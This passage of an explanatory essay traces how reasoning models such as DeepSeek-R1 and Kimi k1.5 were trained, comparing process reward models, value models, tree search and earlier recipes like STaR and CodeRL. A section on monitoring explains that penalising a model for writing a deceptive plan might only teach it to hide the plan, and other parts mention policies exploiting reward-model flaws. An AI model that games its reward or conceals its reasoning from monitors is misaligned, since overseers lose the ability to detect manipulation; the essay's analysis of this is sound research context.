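Moonshot had a more fundamental objection, aimed at value models in particular. Du and colleagues imagine a policy partway through a problem with two possible next steps, one that leads directly to the right answer and one that contains an error. A perfect value model would rate the second step lower, so training would make it less likely. They hypothesize that the bad step is nonetheless extremely valuable, because a policy that takes it, notices the error and recovers can learn the pattern of trial and error.

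The argument doesn't quite hold if the value model is perfect. Suppose the policy solves the problem 60% of the time from a given point, but only 40% of the time after a bad step. A perfect value model gives the bad step an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Kimi's algorithm, which has no value model, gives a response +0.4 if it succeeds and −0.6 if it fails. Averaged over many responses that take the bad step, this comes to 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6, which is also −0.2. Rewarding only the outcome therefore discourages the bad step just as much on average, though with more noise, and it does reinforce the whole pattern of error and recovery whenever a response succeeds.

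The argument is stronger against PRMs, because a PRM can penalise a step regardless of what follows from it. How much harm this does depends on the labelling rule. Suppose GRPO compares three traces for the baker's rolls: the clean one, the recovering one, and one that stops at 10 − 9 = 1. Under the rule used by Uesato and colleagues, every step after a major mistake counts as wrong. An alternative rule could count the steps after "Wait" as correct again. If the PRM gives 1 to correct steps and 0 to wrong ones, the tokens get these advantages:

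| Step | Answer checker | PRM, all steps after a mistake wrong | PRM, corrected steps count as right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: 4 × 6 = 24 | +0.71 | +3.46 | +2 |
| Clean: 24 − 9 = 15 | +0.71 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Recovering: 4 + 6 = 10 | +0.71 | −2.31 | 0 |
| Recovering: 10 − 9 = 1 | +0.71 | −1.73 | +1 |
| Recovering: Wait, 4 × 6 = 24 | +0.71 | −1.15 | +2 |
| Recovering: 24 − 9 = 15 | +0.71 | −0.58 | +1 |
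| Stopping: 4 + 6 = 10 | −1.41 | −1.15 | −2 |
| Stopping: 10 − 9 = 1 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −1 |

Under the stricter rule, training discourages the correction itself. It even penalises the first mistake more in the trace that recovers than in the trace that stops, because the recovering trace contains more steps marked wrong. A policy trained this way would learn to stop after a mistake rather than fix it.

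The more forgiving rule instead gives the correction the highest advantage in its trace. So the objection applies to how researchers had labelled steps until then, not to step rewards in general. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to keep costs down and to simplify their comparison. That was sensible for picking out flawless solutions, but it meant that PRM800K contained almost no information about how to recognise a good recovery.

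### Predicting the outcome of text that corrects itself

A value model needs no step labels because it learns from final rewards, but DeepSeek had doubts about value models too. As responses get longer, the policy more often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the start of a response is less useful for predicting how it will end. After "10 − 9 = 1", for example, the outcome depends on whether the policy later corrects its mistake. The best available prediction is often close to the policy's average success rate on the problem, which GRPO estimates from the other responses in the group without a value model.

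This may help explain why PPO needed careful tuning to keep up with GRPO in the comparison described earlier. The setting in question, called λ, controls how much a token's advantage relies on the value model's predictions. If V(t) is the predicted reward after t tokens, and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

where each δ is the change in the prediction caused by one more token, and the last δ compares the final prediction with the actual reward. (This leaves out a discount factor, which developers usually set to 1 for language models.)

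With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is just the actual reward minus V(t). With λ = 0.95, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later is weighted by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the policy writes "Wait" 100 tokens after a slip and goes on to solve the problem, the recovery barely affects the slip's advantage, which depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions over the few dozen tokens after the slip.

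PPO did badly at the default λ = 0.95 but nearly matched GRPO at λ = 1.0, where the actual outcome reaches every token at full strength. This fits DeepSeek's doubts about value models, but the test used a model with 16 billion parameters, of which only 2.4 billion are active for any one token. The result shows that a common default works poorly for long responses. A well-tuned value model could still be useful, though DeepSeek would have had to train and store a second network about as large as the policy.

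### Step rewards after R1

Researchers who still wanted step rewards responded mainly by looking for ways to avoid the labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes an implicit PRM, a language model trained only on whether whole responses were right. Its score for a response is

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under a reference model)

where β is a constant. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Each term can then serve as a reward for that token, and nobody has to define a step. The researchers trained such models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. In reranking tests on MATH, adding step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

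PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, uses this idea in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how PRIME derives step rewards from outcome labels during training and combines them with the ordinary outcome reward. This answers DeepSeek's first two reasons fairly directly. It also makes retraining easier, because every new batch of checked answers can update the PRM. But PRIME's main model had 7 billion parameters, so its success doesn't show that the method would have been worth the extra computation for R1.

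*GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares plain GRPO with a version that adds step-level supervision. Starting from a model that averaged 15.9% across the benchmarks, GRPO reached 41.0% and the new version 43.6%. Starting from a model that averaged 21.3%, they reached 51.2% and 52.3%. Responses also became 11% to 14% shorter. But on one benchmark with the first model, accuracy fell from 18.3% to 15.0%, and a rival method with intermediate supervision averaged lower than plain GRPO with both models. The responses averaged under 4,000 tokens, less than half the length of R1's on contest problems.

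Step rewards can evidently help by a few points, at least for fairly weak models. Other work from 2026 suggests that DeepSeek's practical complaints were sound. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that precise step labels are still hard to obtain. It also argues that researchers should judge PRMs by the policies they produce, a test that the 2023 reranking results could not provide.

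*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back, when scoring steps, the weakness that answer checkers had removed from scoring outcomes. It proposes having a program check each step instead. This is possible when the steps are operations with declared input and output types, because a program can then check whether each operation returned the right type. It is much harder for a paragraph of ordinary reasoning. DeepSeek's later verifier for proofs gave each proof a single score instead of scoring its steps.

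### From approving the reasoning to monitoring it

Accuracy was not the only reason step rewards had appealed to oversight researchers. Lightman and colleagues argued that step rewards directly encourage a model to reason in a way that people endorse, which makes its reasoning easier to interpret. A model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit its reward. They also hoped to avoid an "alignment tax", the loss of performance that sometimes comes with a safer method. Their PRM chose better answers than the outcome-trained judge, so they called the tax negative and hoped that developers would adopt the method for its performance.

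Uesato and colleagues also thought step feedback could help prevent a system from manipulating the people who judge it. If people judge each action on its own merits, their later judgements don't change the reward for that action, so the system gains nothing by using it to influence them.

Fifteen months after announcing its PRM, OpenAI gave a safety reason for not training user preferences or compliance with its policies into the chain of thought. It wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs that o1 was, for example, manipulating a user, and said this required the model to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form". Penalising a model for writing down a plan to deceive might stop it from deceiving, or might only stop it from writing down the plan.

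These positions are compatible up to a point, since OpenAI hadn't ruled out a PRM that checks arithmetic. Training is less likely to teach a policy to hide a wrong sum than a plan its developer would dislike. But any judge that scores the chain of thought pushes the policy somewhat toward writing whatever scores well. OpenAI didn't leave the model's reasoning entirely alone either. In the same post, it says that it taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, but it doesn't explain how it did this while leaving the chain of thought unaltered.

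The monitoring argument doesn't explain the choices made by DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose stated reasons were cost, reward hacking and the value of learning to recover from mistakes. DeepSeek even used a harmlessness reward model to score R1's chain of thought. An outcome reward still suits a developer who wants to monitor the reasoning, because it puts no direct pressure on the text before the answer, but it also does nothing to keep that text accurate. Uesato and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produces its answer, which is a problem for both rewarding the reasoning and monitoring it.

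## Why did Monte Carlo tree search fail, and what remained of game-playing AI?

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) while developing R1 but gave it up because it was hard to keep improving the model through repeated rounds of search and training. DeepSeek blamed the huge number of ways a text can continue and the difficulty of training a value model to guide the search. Moonshot did not use MCTS for Kimi k1.5 and instead had the model try alternatives within one long chain of thought. Both companies still used other methods that had made game-playing programs strong.

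### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It had started by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero's neural network acts as both a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value model, which predicts the result of the game from the current position. Before each move, the program repeats four steps many times (800 during training):

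1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, it follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree, with the policy's probability for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** The value model predicts the result from there. Older programs played random games to the end instead, hence the name "Monte Carlo".
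4. **Backup.** It includes the prediction in the average value of every move on the path.

Selection has to balance moves that have done well so far against moves that the program has hardly tried. AlphaZero scores each move as

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from this position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploring. It's large for moves that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

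We can treat the baker's problem (4 trays of 6 rolls, with 9 sold) as a one-player game. Each move is a line of working, and the value is the chance of reaching the correct answer, 15. Suppose c = 1 and the search has tried three opening lines 16 times in total, so √N = 4.

| Opening line | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
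| 4 + 6 = 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Let x be the rolls left | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The search picks the third line because it has tried that line only once, even though the first line has a higher average value. If the value model rates the new position at 0.4, the third line's average falls to 0.45 and its bonus to 0.27. Its score is then about 0.72, so the next round goes back to "4 × 6 = 24".

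AlphaZero then learns from the search. After these 17 rounds, the three openings have received 71%, 18% and 12% of the visits, whereas the policy had given them 50%, 30% and 20%. The visits are a better guide than the policy's guess because the program has looked ahead. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the visit shares, and the value model's predictions towards the results of the games. The next search starts with a better policy and value model, so it produces better visit shares. This cycle took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman play, and DeepSeek hoped to reproduce it with text.

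### What DeepSeek tried

DeepSeek describes the attempt in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A chain of thought isn't divided into moves as a game is, so DeepSeek prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps with tags. It then collected questions and ran MCTS on them, using a pre-trained value model to guide the search. It trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs, and repeated the process with the updated models.

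AlphaZero's policy learns from the share of visits the search gave to every move, including those it tried and mostly rejected. DeepSeek mentions training only on the question-answer pairs its search produced. These contain less of what the search found out, which may matter.

The first problem was the number of possible continuations. A Go board has 361 points, so there are at most 129,960 ways to play the first two moves, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion ways to write the first two tokens. Most of these are nonsense, and searching over whole steps avoids listing them, but nobody can list all the sensible next steps in an argument either. The search can consider only the steps that the policy proposes. DeepSeek therefore limited how much the search could extend each node of the tree, and found that the model could then get stuck in local optima,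 which are solutions better than their neighbours in the tree but not the best available.

Suppose the right opening is "4 × 6 = 24", the policy produces it only 20% of the time, and the search is limited to four continuations per node. There's a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of the four is the right opening. Searching longer won't then find it, because AlphaZero's exploration bonus applies only to moves that are already in the tree. This can't happen in Go, where the program adds every legal move. Plain sampling would also soon find the opening, because about 20 of every 100 responses would start with it.

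DeepSeek's other problem was the value model. Go positions are hard to judge, but everything relevant to the result is on the board. A line of reasoning such as "10 − 9 = 1" might lead to a wrong answer or be corrected later, so DeepSeek doubted value models for long chains of thought in general. A bad prediction does more damage in MCTS than in ordinary reinforcement learning because it also determines which solutions the search collects. If the value model rates "4 × 6 = 24" at 0.1, the search will seldom follow that line to a correct answer, and the next round of training will contain few examples that could correct the rating. DeepSeek concluded that AlphaGo had succeeded mainly by repeatedly improving its value model, and that this was hard to do with text.

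DeepSeek did find that MCTS, when paired with a pre-trained value model, can use extra computation at test time to improve a model's answers. But DeepSeek couldn't reliably use those answers to train a better model, which would in turn have improved the next search.

A third possible reason is that the model was too weak. DeepSeek writes that it had these failures early in R1's development, when plain reinforcement learning wasn't working on its smaller models either. It doesn't report the size of the model it used with MCTS, or any scores. If it was a small one, we can't tell how much the search contributed to the failure. DeepSeek's caveat that its failures don't rule out PRMs also applies to MCTS.

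### Writing the search out as text

Moonshot left out MCTS for a different reason. Du and colleagues argue that a language model could learn to carry out the search itself, in its chain of thought.

They start with what a planning program does. It keeps a tree of partial solutions, and a critic comments on each one, with either a number or a sentence. At every point, the program looks at the history so far (the partial solutions it has tried and the critic's comments on them) and decides what to try next. For the baker's rolls, the history might look like this:

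- **Partial solution:** 4 + 6 = 10.
- **Comment:** Wrong, because each tray holds 6 rolls.
- **Partial solution:** 4 × 6 = 24.
- **Comment:** Good, continue.
- **Partial solution:** 24 − 9 = 15.

All of this is text, and without the labels it is close to the recovering trace. With a long enough context, a language model can use the whole search history when it chooses the next token, so it can learn to make the planning program's decisions and the critic's comments by predicting text. The number of tokens replaces the number of rounds of search, which is one reason Moonshot worked so hard on context length.

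In principle, this avoids both of DeepSeek's problems. Researchers don't have to mark off steps or limit the number of continuations, because the model can write a new idea at any point. They also don't have to train a separate value model, because the model's own comments serve the same purpose, and the outcome reward reinforces those comments when they lead to right answers. The model is also easier to run for users, since it writes one sequence of tokens and doesn't need a system for exploring many branches in parallel.

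Du and colleagues say this could work "if feasible", and k1.5's scores show that it was. They didn't train a version of k1.5 with MCTS for comparison, so their results show that k1.5 didn't need tree search to reach scores like o1's, but not that tree search would have made it worse.

DeepSeek similarly describes R1 as a model that has learned to search in context. At OpenAI, Noam Brown and his colleagues had discussed how to get a model to recognise its mistakes and try different approaches. Brown told Sequoia Capital that they decided to try letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and that backtracking and self-correction then appeared almost by themselves. He doesn't explain how they trained the model to think for longer.

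### Is a long chain of thought still search?

In their reconstruction of o1, Zeng and colleagues assumed that any trial and error counts as search. By that definition, a language model that tries one approach after another is searching, but so is almost any other method. A narrower definition is more useful, in which the results of earlier attempts must help decide what to try next. AlphaZero meets it because its formula for choosing which move to explore uses the visit counts and average values from earlier attempts. A language model might also use its earlier attempts this way, or it might write "Wait" and start again at random.

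Experiments could tell these apart. Researchers could compare a single 30,000-token chain of thought with ten separate chains of 3,000 tokens each. If the model uses what it learns along the way, the single chain should do better on problems where failed attempts contain useful information. Researchers could also insert a wrong step and measure how often the model abandons it, or count how often the model returns to an idea it has already rejected.

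R1-Zero's scores suggest that a single chain of thought is an incomplete search. The model did much better on AIME 2024 with a majority vote over 64 answers than with a single answer, so it often gave a wrong answer when the most common answer across its attempts was right. This isn't a fair comparison of methods, though, because the vote used about 64 times as many tokens.

Better evidence comes from formal proofs. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested a simple loop in which a language model edits a proof in Lean, the formal language mentioned earlier, and reads the error messages. After a set number of turns, a model condenses the transcript into a short summary, and work continues from there. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 100 problems from the Putnam competition, the number of turns between summaries made a large difference:

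| Turns between summaries | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 200 | 60 |

So the model benefited from having its recent attempts in full in its context, as Du and colleagues' argument predicts, but the benefit shrank when the history got very long. A search tree doesn't have this weakness, because it stores each result in a fixed place and the formula uses every result, however many there are.

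The same team compared one long attempt with several separate ones. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a single attempt with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well, but with larger budgets, repeated attempts succeeded more often than a single one.

In these experiments, then, the models were searching in the narrower sense. But Lean identifies exactly which lines of a proof fail, whereas a model working on the baker's rolls in ordinary text has only its own judgement, so the results can't show how well R1 or k1.5 searches without such help. They do show that a long context can carry a real search, and that this search works differently from AlphaZero's. For example, nothing ensures that the model will try a neglected alternative or keeps it from going round in circles.

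### Where tree search did work

Other researchers did get a cycle like AlphaZero's to work on mathematics, with much smaller models than R1. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. They used MCTS to find step-by-step solutions to 747,000 problems, trained a policy and a PRM on the results, and repeated this for four rounds. The score on the MATH benchmark rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above o1-preview. On AIME, the system solved an average of 8 of 15 problems.

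That is close to what DeepSeek had attempted, so MCTS isn't bound to fail on text. But the comparison is limited because the final system also searches at test time, guided by the PRM. The 31-point gain therefore combines the effects of better models and test-time search, which DeepSeek had also found helpful.

The steps also had a check that ordinary reasoning lacks. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), each step in rStar-Math consists of an explanation and a piece of Python code, which the system runs to verify the step. This format clearly answers DeepSeek's question of what a step is. Running the code catches steps that don't execute, but it can miss other mistakes. For example, a program that adds 4 and 6 runs and prints 10, even though the baker's problem calls for multiplication.

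*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS within reinforcement learning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has no value model and checks only the final answers, not the individual steps. It builds a tree of reasoning steps and passes the results of these checks back up the tree, with more credit for later steps. If a path of 20 steps ends in a right answer, for example, the last step gets +1, the tenth gets +0.5 and the first gets +0.1. A wrong answer sends back negative credit, but it can't make a step's score negative once that step has led to a right answer. A mistake that the model later corrects can therefore keep a positive score, whereas a strict PRM would penalize it.

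| Training | Added computation (GPU hours) | Average over six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | – | 61.70% |
| More ordinary reinforcement learning | 326 | 61.78% |
| Much more ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 330 | 62.95% |

Search was clearly the better use of the extra computation here, but the gain was small, about half a problem out of 30 on AIME 2024. It also came on top of earlier gains from outcome rewards. The starting model was a small one trained on R1's outputs, then put through about 24,000 GPU hours of ordinary reinforcement learning, by which point it had stopped improving much.

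Wu and colleagues' first version, with a simpler rule for passing credit up the tree, lowered the average to 60.27%. To do better, they needed a new credit rule, separate scores for each step and a different way of choosing which part of the tree to extend. They used the search only on problems that the model usually failed, because building a tree for every problem would have taken too much compute. On very hard problems, a single tree took about 18 minutes.

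Small models may gain more from tree search because their chains of thought are short and they are worse at noticing their own mistakes. The search forces them to try alternatives. A model of R1's size can do more of this without the search, and each branch takes far more compute to generate. None of these studies tested the same search on small and large models, so this is a guess.

### Proofs that a program can check

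MCTS has its clearest successes in proving theorems in Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July, after it and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* explains that AlphaProof's core is AlphaZero, with steps of a Lean proof in place of moves.

A year later, a system from the company Harmonic solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. *Aristotle* (2025) describes how it works, and one can see from the description why DeepSeek's two problems are less serious in Lean:

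- **Too many continuations.** The policy still has to propose steps, since there are endless ways to write one. But Lean runs each step and reports what remains to be proved. If two differently worded steps leave the same thing to prove, the system merges them, so it doesn't waste its search on paraphrases.
- **A value model that is hard to train.** What remains to be proved is a complete description of the position, much like a Go board. Earlier mistakes don't matter if they left no trace in it. Harmonic trained the value model on positions that the search had proved and on others that it had disproved or failed to prove after a lot of effort.

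Aristotle only partly descends from AlphaZero, however. Its model writes a hidden chain of thought before proposing each step, and a second part of the system drafts proofs in ordinary language and splits them into short lemmas for the search to prove. During the IMO, Harmonic also retrained the model on its own attempts at the problems. Harmonic doesn't report how many of the five problems the tree search could have solved alone.

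Even in Lean, the advantage of a specialised search has since become much less clear. AlphaProof solved 50 of 100 formalised research problems with known solutions. Moalla and colleagues matched that score with their simple loop and DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. This shows that a general reasoning model can now reach the same score without tree search, but not that AlphaProof would have done better without it, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is a much newer model.

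A comparison with a newer Google system, AlphaProof Nexus, is fairer because both systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the full version of Nexus, in which language models write and revise incomplete proofs and can call AlphaProof to fill gaps. The tree search is now a tool inside a larger system run by language models. On the five Erdős problems mentioned above, the full version succeeded 76% of the time at an average of $317 per success, while the simple loop succeeded 82.5% of the time at $121. On a sixth problem, the full version found a proof, while all sixteen of the simple loop's attempts ended with Lean running out of time.

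### The case for game search

Brown argued for game search in his interview with Sequoia Capital by pointing to AlphaGo, which took about 30 seconds for each move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly. He said it "clearly benefited a lot by that extra thinking time", and he thinks people underappreciated this back then. The neural networks were general, but MCTS doesn't carry over even to every game, as his example of poker showed. He thinks o1 matters because its way of thinking for longer works in many fields.

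Others put more weight on learning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, have argued that AI systems should increasingly learn from experience, that is, from the results of their own actions, because human examples limit what they can achieve. Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data* bills an interview with Silver and a colleague about their company as "A Superlearner for the Age of Experience". Sutton is also known for the "bitter lesson", which Moalla and colleagues summarise as the prediction that general methods which scale with computation will beat methods built on human knowledge of a field.

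In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton included search among the general methods, but to use MCTS with a language model, DeepSeek had to decide what counted as a step and how far the search could extend each node. Sutton warned against this kind of human design. Letting the model think for longer required fewer such decisions.

Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, says in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that researchers developed PPO with Atari games and simulated environments. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which derives from PPO, so R1's training draws partly on research on games, even though neither algorithm includes search.

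AlphaZero combined four ideas that one can adopt separately, and R1-Zero and k1.5 adopted them to different degrees:

| Idea in AlphaZero | R1-Zero | Kimi k1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from the result | yes, plus a small format reward | yes, plus a length reward |
| Learning without human examples | no worked solutions to imitate, but a base model trained on human text | no, the model had examples of long reasoning first |
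| Search before acting | in the chain of thought, without a tree | in the chain of thought, without a tree |
| Value model | no | no |

Of the ideas behind game-playing AI, rewarding the final result carried over best to reasoning models. Silver and Sutton can fairly point out that R1-Zero learned to check its work from rewards for right answers, without anyone showing it how. But its experience was narrower than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero could play an unlimited number of games, with the winner decided by the rules, while DeepSeek depended on tens of thousands of problems, most of which people had written and solved.

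Learning without human examples survived only in a weak form. R1-Zero started from a model trained on human text, so in that respect it is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero. Brown says many reinforcement learning researchers had come to see AlphaGo's use of human data as an impurity. He thinks their interest in learning from scratch is partly why they overlooked what large models trained on human text could do.

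The idea of searching before acting survived if one accepts Brown's broad version of it. As he expected, all three reasoning models do better when they think for longer. But that version doesn't specify a mechanism, and someone who had only read about chain-of-thought prompting might have expected the same. The more specific prediction, that a reasoning model would need a search tree and a value model to guide the search, was wrong for R1 and k1.5. OpenAI has never disclosed whether o1's training used either.

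## Which earlier work supplied the parts of the outcome-reward recipe?

Most parts of the recipe had been published by 2022, and a question-answering system from 2016 already combined several of them. In both DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, the model writes out its working, produces many responses to each problem and is rewarded mostly for correct answers. A policy-gradient algorithm, which makes rewarded responses more probable, updates the model while limiting how far it drifts, and does so without a value model. The researchers who first used these parts had quite different aims, such as generating better database queries or more pleasant melodies.

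### Working before the answer

Wei and colleagues popularized chains of thought in 2022, but they credit Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to write out its reasoning on algebra problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write down intermediate computations, mainly for tasks involving programs.

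Both approaches needed training data that included reasoning steps, which is expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could be enough, but the benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than when they answered directly.

They also read 50 chains of thought that had led a Google model to the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. The sample was small and the problems were easy, but the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to reward correct answers without checking the reasoning.

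### Grade-school problems and a trained verifier

Three months before that paper, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had tried to improve the same kind of reasoning with a second model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on written solutions to grade-school problems. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, some 57,000 times as many as the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3. They wanted a method that improved faster with size and data.

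Contractors wrote the 8,500 problems in GSM8K and explained their solutions in ordinary language. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the GSM8K team repaired or removed those where the answers disagreed.

The method had five steps:

1. The team fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because with more training its solutions became too similar to one another.
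2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
3. The team labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
4. A second model, the verifier, learned from these roughly 750,000 labels to predict the probability that a solution was right.
5. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

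With the full training set, a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that generated a single solution. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as roughly the gain from making the model 30 times larger. But the smaller models use more computation at test time. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so generating 100 solutions with the small model takes over three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, and the verifier still has to score them all.

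The verifier also had some of the weaknesses that later researchers found in other learned judges. Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues think that a larger pool eventually contains solutions that fool the verifier. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

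DeepSeek and Moonshot kept the second and third steps of this method but used the labels differently. Cobbe and colleagues used them to train only the verifier. If the generator made the slip "4 + 6 = 10" in half of its solutions to the baker's problem, it would keep making it that often, and the verifier would have to find a solution without it. In R1-Zero and k1.5, the labels are rewards used to train the policy itself, so the policy learns to make the slip less often or to correct it.

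Neither company's main training loop uses a verifier to pick the best answer. However, OpenAI used a learned scorer after training to pick answers for o1's best exam result.

### Training on the solutions that work

The next step was to train the generator on its own correct solutions, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues did in *STaR* (2022), five months after the verifier paper. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it answer thousands of questions. They then fine-tuned the original model on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process with the improved model.

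A model learns nothing this way from questions it gets wrong. For these, the team gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked it to write a justification, and then trained it on the justification without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%. The same model trained on answers alone scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

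Zelikman and colleagues name Expert Iteration, a method from game-playing AI, as an inspiration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method runs much the same cycle as AlphaZero, with a slow tree search as the "expert" and a neural network that imitates it as the "apprentice". In one test, the search guided by the network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance.

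STaR keeps the loop but has no tree search or value model. Its "expert" is a comparison with the known answer, so it never improves. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If three of four solutions to the baker's problem are right, STaR makes those three more probable and ignores the fourth, whereas GRPO also makes the fourth less probable.

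The third stage of R1's training was very close to a round of STaR.

*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) used such a loop before game research did. It trained a network to answer questions by writing short programs that look up facts in Freebase, a large database. The researchers had questions and answers to train on but no example programs, so they had the network propose many programs for each question. They ran these programs, kept the best one found so far, trained the network on it, and searched again.

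They then applied reinforcement learning with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The reward depended only on how well a program's final result matched the right answer. They subtracted a baseline from each reward, which was the average reward for that question across the programs the network considered most probable. They mention a separate network for predicting this baseline only as an idea for the future. In the earlier search for good programs, they moved from easier programs to harder ones. All of this reappears in the recipes of January 2025.

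Liang and colleagues also described a version of the lucky trace. If someone was born and died in the same city, a program that looks up the place of birth will correctly answer a question about the place of death. The program gets the full reward, but it will give the wrong answer for most other people.

### Rewards from running code

Other groups soon based rewards on the results of running programs. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to turn questions into database queries and computed its reward by running the queries. Their system returned the right result for 59.4% of questions, compared with 35.9% for the best earlier system, though some of the gain came from building the structure of queries into the network.

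Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, extended the idea to Python programs for problems from coding websites. Their reward had four levels:

- −1 if the program didn't compile
- −0.6 if it crashed
- −0.3 if it ran but failed a test
- +1 if it passed every test

They subtracted from this the reward of the program the model considered most likely. They also trained a critic, a smaller network that predicts the test result, and used its predictions to weight each token separately. They thought a single reward for all tokens was too crude, since one misplaced space can make an otherwise good Python program fail.

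Their experiments seemed to confirm this. The model had 770 million parameters, and the test set had 5,000 problems:

| Training | Problems solved on the first try |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 2.00% |
| Reinforcement learning, same reward for every token | 1.62% |
| Reinforcement learning with the critic | 2.20% |

With one reward for the whole program, reinforcement learning made the model worse. The differences are small (2.00% is 100 problems and 1.62% is 81), but a careful reader in 2022 could have concluded that outcome rewards needed a critic. DeepSeek and Moonshot later got good results without a critic, using far larger models and many samples per problem.

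In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) used tests mainly to choose among finished programs. AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded about 99% of them for failing the example tests, grouped the rest by their outputs, and submitted at most ten. In simulated Codeforces contests, it finished slightly below the middle of the field on average, better than any earlier computer system.

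AlphaCode learned from human submissions already marked right or wrong, and its training included no reward based on the results of running its own programs. It is therefore a closer precursor to the selection procedure OpenAI built for o1 at the informatics olympiad than to the rewards used to train R1 and k1.5.

The AlphaCode team helped address a shortage of good tests, a problem DeepSeek and Moonshot later faced. The team made new tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an input only if 30 known correct solutions gave the same output. In its checks, this and some filtering cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Both companies also used known solutions to decide which generated tests to keep.

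### Limits on drift

A policy trained to maximise a reward with too little constraint can lose what it learned in pre-training. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) addressed this problem in melody generation. The network had learned from existing music, but its melodies lacked structure, so the researchers rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They also penalised it for moving away from a fixed copy of the original network, because they doubted that the rules captured everything that makes a melody good.

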